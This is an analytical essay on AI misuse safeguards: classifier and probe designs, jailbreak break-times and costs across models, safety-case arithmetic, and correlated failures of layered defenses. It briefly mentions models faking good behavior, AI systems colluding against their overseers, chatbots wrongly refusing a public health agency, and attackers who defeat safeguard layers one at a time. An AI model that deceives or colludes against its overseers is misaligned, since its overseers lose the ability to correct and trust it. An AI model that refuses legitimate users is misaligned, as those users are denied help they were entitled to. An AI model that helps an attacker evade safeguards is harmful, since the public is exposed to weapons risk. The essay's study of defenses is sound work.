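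Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

In an automated test using jailbreaks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the model refused more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also caused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests to be refused and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

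The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks in Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty was an earlier and stricter version. No participant got more than six of the ten forbidden questions answered in full detail. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an ordinary bug in the code around the classifier. The service had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier correctly flagged an answer.

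### The cheaper version of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the request. To save money, a much cheaper check screens everything first and passes on only what seems suspicious.

The low-compute check is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the numbers that make up the main model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The main model has to calculate those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

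The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. For those exchanges the service calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A "serious hole" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

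| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious holes found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

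The new design adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with about 24% for the older one. It refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those requests are presumably harmful. Developers can therefore no longer justify going without good classifiers by saying they cost too much or drive customers away.

The evidence on security is thinner. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious hole, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. But if the final system were as easy to break as the older design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious holes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result suggests that the final system is harder to break but doesn't prove it. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

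Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a worse model. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right on a difficult science test, but only 49% under one of the jailbreaks and 32% under another. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would have trouble using such a model for a long project. However, Anthropic expects attackers to find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model.

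### Differences between topics and companies

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer forbidden questions about biological misuse, and over seven hours for the later one.

This is real progress, but the factor of 40 overstates it a little. The 10-minute attack was already public, so the first developer could have improved on 10 minutes just by blocking that attack. For the second model, the expert had to invent a new attack, and AISI thinks a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

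Protection depends heavily on the topic. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers built their best classifiers for biology first, and AISI notes that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without frustrating legitimate users. Experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5 on malicious cyber requests, so strong protection has probably spread beyond biology, at least at OpenAI.

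Which company built the model matters about as much. According to Davies, some developers' latest models took around 30 minutes to break, while others took around five hours. More intelligent models are not automatically safer. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' spending on safeguards.

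Figures from the second half of 2026 show an even wider range. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own automated software. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

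An attacker could pay less than that, because the software tries a fixed stock of techniques, while a skilled person can adapt. AISI's experts had broken pre-release versions of GPT-5.6, in some cases within hours, although the released model may have been somewhat harder to break. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, ten hours of such work would cost $2,000.

Other tests found little protection in some models. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro in 98–100% of cases. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88% on major chatbots. The chatbots also refused to help the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, so filters can block legitimate users even when they fail to stop attackers.

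Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the newest estimates of the chance that one attempt to get a model's help with a weapon succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for biological weapons was 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% and 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer about biological weapons after 24 tries on Astra or 11 on Neon. But repeated tries can get an account banned, and one answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak. Skill also matters, since only about a quarter of the 4,508 people in Gray Swan's public testing broke any model.

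FAR.AI argues that security depends on the capable model with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker can try another model when one refuses. This is true for any task that Grok 4.5 can do as well as Fable 5. But strong safeguards on the leading models still block harmful tasks that only those models can do.

### Turning hours into a risk estimate

Whether seven hours is a lot depends on who is attacking and how long they will keep trying. A developer can assess this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can first try to argue that a model can't help with serious harm. If it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low.

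*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument for an imaginary developer. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. Because banning the testers would keep interrupting their search, the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

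The estimate covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In the model, safeguards work only by costing them time. Everyone could eventually get the same help, but some give up first. The calculation is

expected harm per year = number of attempts × average chance of success × harm per success.

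Suppose 100 people try each year (all figures in this example are invented). For every month of useful work with the model, the safeguards make them spend about three weeks looking for jailbreaks and five weeks replacing banned accounts. The work therefore takes three times as long, and someone who gives up after three months has received only one month of help. The last three columns of the table give each person's chance of success.

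| Gives up after | People | Without the AI model | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.045 |

Without the AI model, an attack succeeds about once in 77 years. With the unprotected model, one succeeds about once in five years, and with the protected model, about once in 22 years. The safeguards remove 82% of the risk the model would otherwise add. Two-thirds of the remaining successes come from the ten most patient people. If each success killed 1,000 people, the protected model would add 32 expected deaths a year, which the developer would compare with a limit it had set in advance.

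A universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find and then kept working would delay a three-month project by only one working day. Longer delays have to come from bans, fixes, and novices being slower than experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. If a developer fixed the jailbreak every week, an expert who needed seven hours to find each new one would lose 84 hours over twelve weeks, which is tolerable. A novice who needed ten times as long would spend 70 hours a week on jailbreaks and have no time for the project.

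Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. In their example, attackers still have a lot of work to do, so the risk takes three months to pass the limit. A developer that reacts within a month is therefore in time. This reasoning fails for harms that need only a few requests, such as an attack with a single exploit.

The larger weakness is that nobody knows the inputs. Experts have to guess how many people try, how patient they are and how much an AI model helps them. Clymer and colleagues themselves call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful because a developer has to write its guesses down, and a critic can then change one and check whether the conclusion still holds.

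The measured input, the testers' time, also has problems. Far more people attack a model after release than before, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release.

### Compared with the price of exploits

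The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours resembles the rise in exploit prices. In both cases companies added layers, and attackers had to work longer to get through them. Jailbreaks are still far cheaper than the best phone exploits, though.

It is also unclear whether break times are still rising. The later results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show no clear increase, but they cover different topics, and the testers have improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so break times could stay constant even as defenses improve.

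Automated tools now do part of the work of finding jailbreaks, so breaking a safeguard takes less human effort. A safety case based only on human hours would therefore overestimate how long the safeguards delay an attacker. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. But their examples are tampering with training data and retraining finished models, which provide little evidence about jailbreaks of hosted models.

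Developers can also automate their own searches, and only they can fix what they find. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defenses against misuse until recently but has become less so. FAR.AI's results give some reason for this change. The same automated software that broke Grok 4.5 for $58 found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so automation has not yet cancelled out the benefit of investing in safeguards.

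## Whether safeguard layers fail together

The time or money it takes to break a hosted model measures the combined strength of its safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. A second classifier helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses, and two classifiers trained in similar ways may miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks pass both. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, more get through. For two layers with the same miss rate p and a correlation r between their misses, the share that passes both is

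p² + r × p(1 − p).

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same attacks.

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.3 between the two layers' failures, 3.7% of attacks get through both, almost four times the 1% that independence would predict. The second layer is still worth having, since the first alone misses 10%.

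Adding layers widens the gap between the risks from independent and correlated failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Safeguard layers can have correlated failures even if they share no parts. Suppose there are two layers, and 20% of attacks are hard to recognize, perhaps because they are in a rare language. Each layer catches all the easy attacks and misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other layer. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, but 5% get past both, so the layers' failures have a correlation of 0.44.

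All these figures are averages over a fixed collection of attacks, and a determined attacker does much better than the average. Someone looking for a prompt that passes both layers discards the failures and keeps the one that works. If 1% of independent attempts succeed, finding that prompt takes 100 attempts on average, and if 3.7% succeed, it takes 27. The attacker can then use the prompt again and again until the developer fixes the hole, and during that time the two layers together stop nothing. Researchers have also defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its layers in turn, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

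### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Safeguards can fail together even when no attacker is searching for weaknesses. Engineers who build safety-critical systems faced this problem decades ago with ordinary bugs. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system compares their answers. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

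In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

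Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one student's program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that the researchers first examined all appeared at both universities, so they can't be blamed on one teacher. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them.

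These were small programs for a single task, the longest about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than we would predict by assuming that the versions fail independently. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Let m be the average chance that a team's program fails, and v the variance of that chance from one input to another. For two teams that work in the same way,

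chance that both fail = m² + v.

A variance is never negative, so more attacks pass both layers than if the layers failed independently, unless every attack is equally hard to catch. In the example with attacks in a rare language, m is 10% and v is 4%, so m² + v gives the 5% of attacks that pass both layers.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. This covariance can be negative, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the second layer in the example missed half of a different 20% of attacks, no attack would pass both layers.

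People running real projects rarely know the covariance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed the evidence and found that using different versions of a program clearly gives some improvement in reliability. Experts disagreed about how much, and it was hard to assess how dependent the versions in a particular system were.

### One system everywhere

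In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security experts warned that a single flaw in Windows could expose nearly all personal computers at once, because almost all of them ran it. Their report, *CyberInsecurity*, called this a monoculture, much like a region whose only crop can be destroyed by one disease, and urged governments to encourage alternatives. A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors published the report. Geer promptly lost his job at a security company that had Microsoft as a customer.

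David Aucsmith of Microsoft replied that monocultures are hard to find in practice. Other critics said variety is expensive, because a company that runs three operating systems needs people who can secure all three. Variety also gives an intruder who needs only one way in more systems to try.

A simple example supports that last objection. Suppose each of two operating systems has an independent 10% chance of a devastating worm in a given year. A company that uses only one of them has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. A company that divides its machines equally between them has only a 1% chance of losing everything, but a 19% chance of losing at least half. The expected loss is the same, but variety makes total losses rarer and partial losses more common. Safeguards in series differ because an attacker has to get past all of them, so a second layer of a different kind can only help,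 unless it brings flaws of its own, as the scanner Trivy did.

The biggest common-cause failure so far was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that looks for intruders and runs partly inside the Windows kernel. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Many of them crashed again at every restart until someone repaired them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

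These machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at hospitals, banks and airlines that had chosen the same well-regarded product. Macs with Falcon kept working, and so did Windows computers with other security software. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. It later began releasing such updates in stages.

A hosted AI model's safeguards change for every user at once, so a faulty classifier would reach everyone as quickly as a good one. Many companies also build their products on the same few models, so one jailbreak may work in all those products.

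### Seven alignment techniques and their weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether methods for making AI safe share weaknesses. They study alignment, which means getting a model itself to behave as its developers intend, rather than stopping people from misusing it. For their theoretical analysis, they took seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged from the literature which techniques each condition threatens.

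| Condition | Techniques at risk, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the technique's cost | 2 | 1 |
| AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude against the people overseeing them | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model harmful in general | 4 | 0 |
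| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | 6 | 0 |

Three of the techniques are easy to add to companies' existing model training: having people rate the model's answers, having an AI model rate them, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a company that used them together would have three layers with largely the same weaknesses.

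Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which should expose a model that is faking good behavior. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and it resists most of the other conditions. If the two are compatible and debate works in practice, together they would leave only the last row of the table uncovered, but neither point is settled. Some techniques with few weaknesses are expensive, so companies in a race are unlikely to adopt them.

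The counts don't measure how likely each condition is, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail at different times. Some of the judgments are also shaky. For example, in a technique called iterated amplification, people divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai's summary table lists this technique as having no risk from deception or collusion, but they write in the text that both could happen. They describe their work as highly exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of questions for experiments than as an estimate of risk.

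### Shared errors among language models

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) provides the clearest measurement of shared errors among AI safeguards. It tested checks meant to block harmful actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. One check was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were language-model judges, which read the action and decide whether to allow it. The main test used 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

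| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts such results into a number of independent layers,

n = ln(share missed by both) / ln(average miss rate),

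using the geometric mean as the average. For the two judges this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Across all the pairs tested, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

Improving one layer can also fail to improve the whole system. Adding rules about cloud computing cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught only actions that three judges together already caught.

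The good result for rules warrants some caution because Yang developed the rule list and most of the test actions came from the same project, which had added rules when its tests exposed gaps. On unfamiliar cloud-related actions, the rules missed 53%. On dangerous commands collected by another team, the failures of the rules and the judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules' patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Yang therefore says the tests did not establish that the layers fail independently.

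Language models make the same mistakes on other tasks too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On some tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

Kohli measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

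k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39 on the main test, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. People often disagree on these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers, but all nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions.

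These results also matter for N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models can write extra versions of a program at little cost. Versions written by similar models could easily share more faults than the versions Knight and Leveson's students wrote.

Two safeguards can fail together because they work alike or because some attacks are hard to stop, and it is difficult to tell which. To investigate, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. They first attacked the unprotected model several times and measured how much the successful requests overlapped between runs. No two safeguards' failures were measurably more correlated than the results of those runs. Much of the overlap arose because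 the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

One of the seven safeguards, a classifier, provided nearly all the protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the other six individually, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When they attacked those six as one system, 57% got through, more than the separate tests predicted. A developer who tests safeguards one at a time and calculates their combined protection from the results may therefore overestimate it.

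### Making layers more independent

Layers fail together less often if they learn from different data or use different signals. The two classifiers in Anthropic's first published design learned from the same examples, so both could miss a type of request that the examples left out. The probe in Anthropic's newer design avoids some of this overlap by reading the model's internal activity instead of the text. Account monitoring adds information that no single conversation contains, such as how many requests a user has sent this week and how they paid.

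A weak layer can be valuable if it fails independently of the other layers. Suppose a developer has a classifier that misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second classifier that also misses 10%, with the correlation of 0.43 that Yang's two judges had, would let about 5% of attacks past both. Adding a crude check that misses half of all attacks, but independently of the first classifier, would also let 5% through. The crude check may be much cheaper to run than the second classifier.

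Layers that fail independently refuse more harmless requests in total than layers that fail together, because any layer can block a request. If two layers each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, and always the same ones, the system refuses 1%. If their errors are independent, it refuses almost 2%, and with ten such layers it refuses nearly 10%. A layer that stops attacks the others miss will often also refuse harmless requests the others allow.

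Combining safeguards can block even more harmless requests than this arithmetic suggests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the model refused 8% of harmless requests without any safeguards. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused in at least one test, but the system with all seven refused 83%. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that none had caused alone. The experiment used an old model and badly matched safeguards. Anthropic's probe and classifier, which engineers designed to work together, refuse very few ordinary requests.

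Checks outside the model can be more independent than any check that reads its text. A jailbreak changes what the model writes, but it does not give the user a verified laboratory job or supply materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, so a person with complete instructions may still be unable to buy the DNA they call for.

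AI can weaken these checks too. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools for designing proteins could alter known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then improved it. The checks also delay legitimate laboratories. AI developers don't control the checks, and their classifiers can't close the gap left by a supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

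Someone planning a cyberattack may need only a computer, so there is no purchase to check. The most independent layers are then the target's own patches, network segmentation and backups. A jailbreak doesn't remove them, although the model's answers may help the attacker get past them.

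## Losses that can be repaired and losses that cannot

Some attacks will get past every layer of defense, however many independent layers a defender adds. Commercial security can tolerate these failures because most of the losses are small and somebody can reimburse them. Payment cards are the clearest example. According to the trade publication Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024 on $51.92 trillion of card transactions, or 6.43 cents per $100. A shop can cover that loss by raising its prices very slightly. The report's regional shares imply a rate of about 10 cents in the United States and 5 cents elsewhere. The Nilson Report expects losses to reach $48.5 billion by 2034 while the rate keeps falling, because card use will grow faster than fraud.

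### Undoing a transaction

Lampson, who had argued that people sensibly buy only as much security as their losses justify, later developed this into a design principle he called retroactive security. Microsoft's *Retroactive security*, the abstract of his talk, states that 40 years of experience prove access control doesn't work. Lampson wanted to focus on what had actually happened rather than on everything that might happen. According to Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Retroactive Security* (2012), he held that burglars fear punishment rather than locks, and that finance is secure mainly because banks can undo almost any transaction and thieves are likely to go to jail.

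When a cardholder disputes a strange charge, the bank that issued the card refunds the money and reclaims it from the merchant's bank. The merchant's bank then takes it from the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder made the purchase. For this to work, the banks need a record of the payment, good evidence of who made it, a way to reverse it, and somebody solvent to bear the loss, since the thief still has the goods. Lampson therefore put more weight on authentication and auditing than on detailed rules about who may do what.

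Two thefts show the value of being able to reverse a payment. In 2016 hackers ordered transfers of $951 million from the New York account of Bangladesh's central bank. Banks blocked or reversed most of them, and the thieves got away with about $81 million. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Nobody could reverse those transfers, because the cryptocurrency's designers had deliberately left out any way to do so.

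Punishment seems to matter less online than Lampson thought. Richard Clayton, who studies cybercrime at Cambridge, concluded in a 2019 talk that cybercriminals largely act with impunity, according to a summary on Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2019), in *Entries Tagged "cybersecurity"*). Clayton also found that people spend more on defense than they lose to attacks.

When the audience asked about critical scenarios, Lampson replied that retroactive security would be imperfect but better than the existing situation. That answer is reasonable for a bank, but it doesn't help with harm that nobody can reverse.

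### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

In June 2019 Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, published an essay called "Cybersecurity is not very important", which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) excerpts at length. Odlyzko wrote that security experts had promised that engineers could build truly secure systems with enough money and control, and had threatened a "digital Pearl Harbor" if they didn't get it. He considered both claims unfounded. Nobody had learned to build a secure system of any real complexity, companies had relied on minor patches, and the catastrophe had not come. Most organizations had not even adopted simple protections that had been available for decades. He concluded that the accountants who refused to pay for more had been right.

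Odlyzko asked whether any cyber disaster had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico. Even now, the answer appears to be no. The table compares the hurricane with some of the costliest computer failures on record.

| Event | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Victims worldwide |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | The 500 largest American companies, without Microsoft |
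| Ransomware at Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | The company's owner |
| Attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | The British economy |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | $90 billion | Damage, mostly in Puerto Rico |

NotPetya cost less than a third as much as a year of card fraud. Healey and Jain found that insurers' payouts for catastrophic cyber incidents were the only measure of harm that was clearly falling. Money is only part of the harm, but they could find no solid figures on how many people have died because of cyberattacks, for instance when a hospital lost its systems.

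Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that a digital Pearl Harbor would surely come, and that governments should prepare to recover from it, as they should from a solar storm that knocks out the same networks. For ordinary organizations he recommended backups that are hard to corrupt. He even saw a use for verified software in backup systems, since these can be small enough for engineers to prove correct.

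His optimism depends on two conditions that may not last. He believed that only sophisticated adversaries with plenty of money and time could launch a massive attack, but AI has since made exploits cheap to develop. He was also writing mostly about losses of data and money. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier worried that security would become a matter of life and death as computers gained control of physical things such as cars.

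### The average loss and the first success

Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and that criminals make 10,000 attempts. On average, one succeeds. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If each attempted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 63%. A bank cares more about its total losses. If it faces 100 million attempts a year and loses $5,000 on each success, it can expect about 10,000 successes and a loss of $50 million. If the attempts are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than about 2%, so the bank can budget for it. But if one success would start an epidemic, the chance of at least one success matters more than the expected number.

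| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average successes in 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the bank's losses by 90%, which any security department would consider a great success, but a catastrophe is still more likely than not. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe to 1% requires protections another hundred times better.

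Far fewer people try to start epidemics than try to steal card numbers, which greatly reduces the risk. But if there were 100 attempts a year and one in 10,000 succeeded, the chance of a disaster would be about 1% each year and 39% over 50 years.

The average is still a sensible way to compare policies. A 1% yearly chance of ten million deaths is an average of 100,000 deaths a year, which would justify enormous spending. But nobody would observe that average, because in 99 years out of 100 there would be no deaths and the protections would look perfect.

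### Learning from failures people survive

Most improvements in computer security followed a failure. Gates changed Microsoft's priorities after the worms of 2001, and CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages after one crashed 8.5 million machines. Both companies and their customers survived these failures and could learn from them.

It is very hard to know how good a protection is if it has never failed. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts to break it are all unsuccessful, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below one in a million, one would therefore need three million unsuccessful attempts. At 100 attempts a year, that would take 30,000 years.

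People can also learn from failures that hurt nobody. Airlines study near misses as well as crashes. A tester who finds a jailbreak has defeated a real safeguard without making a weapon. Researchers can place test orders with DNA suppliers or watch novices work with a harmless virus. But these exercises measure one layer at a time, and nobody can run the whole attack to find out how often the layers fail together.

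### Whether AI can follow the same path

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can handle the misuse of AI largely as it handled cyberattacks, with many defenses outside the model. Their main argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is that a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees may ask one model to summarize public profiles and another to write a persuasive email, and either request could come from a marketing department. Better defenses are email filters, browser warnings and limits on what a stolen account can reach, which also work against criminals who don't use AI. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

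In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. They recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Companies patched their software and paid for bug reports, and governments did not respond by restricting computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this process was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk, and that the US government has so far done little to build the resilience they recommend.

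They are clearly right about phishing, but less convincing when they write that defenses against existing bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI. If a supplier's checks stop nine attackers in ten, and AI raises the number of capable attackers from ten to 100, the number who get through rises from one to ten. Relying mainly on outside defenses is also no reason to go without safeguards on the model itself, since Anthropic's newest published classifiers add less than 1% to the cost of running a model.

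Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, agrees that the lasting defenses lie outside the model but puts more value on the months that safeguards can provide. In the March 2026 Cognitive Revolution episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he describes the standard plan for biological and cyber misuse. Developers use safeguards and vetted access to create a "window" in which governments and companies can prepare for pandemics and improve security. He doesn't think the safeguards are very strong and is uncertain whether the plan will work. As a civil servant, he declined to put a number on the risk.

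A few months can help a software company a lot because it can use the time to find and fix its own flaws, but they help a health ministry much less if it needs years to build vaccine factories. Each new model brings another period of this kind, but only for the abilities that are new in that model.

Others want assurance before release when the harm would be irreversible. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to him, the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI develops abilities even its makers did not foresee, which he thinks justifies rules that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Irving gives the strongest reason for caution in another interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, recorded in June 2026. He says developers can try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but a serious enough failure of alignment may be irreversible. He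 was discussing models that act against their developers' intentions, but the same reasoning applies to a person who misuses a model to start an epidemic. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and, as James Anderson pointed out long ago, testers who fail to break a safeguard have not proved that it holds.

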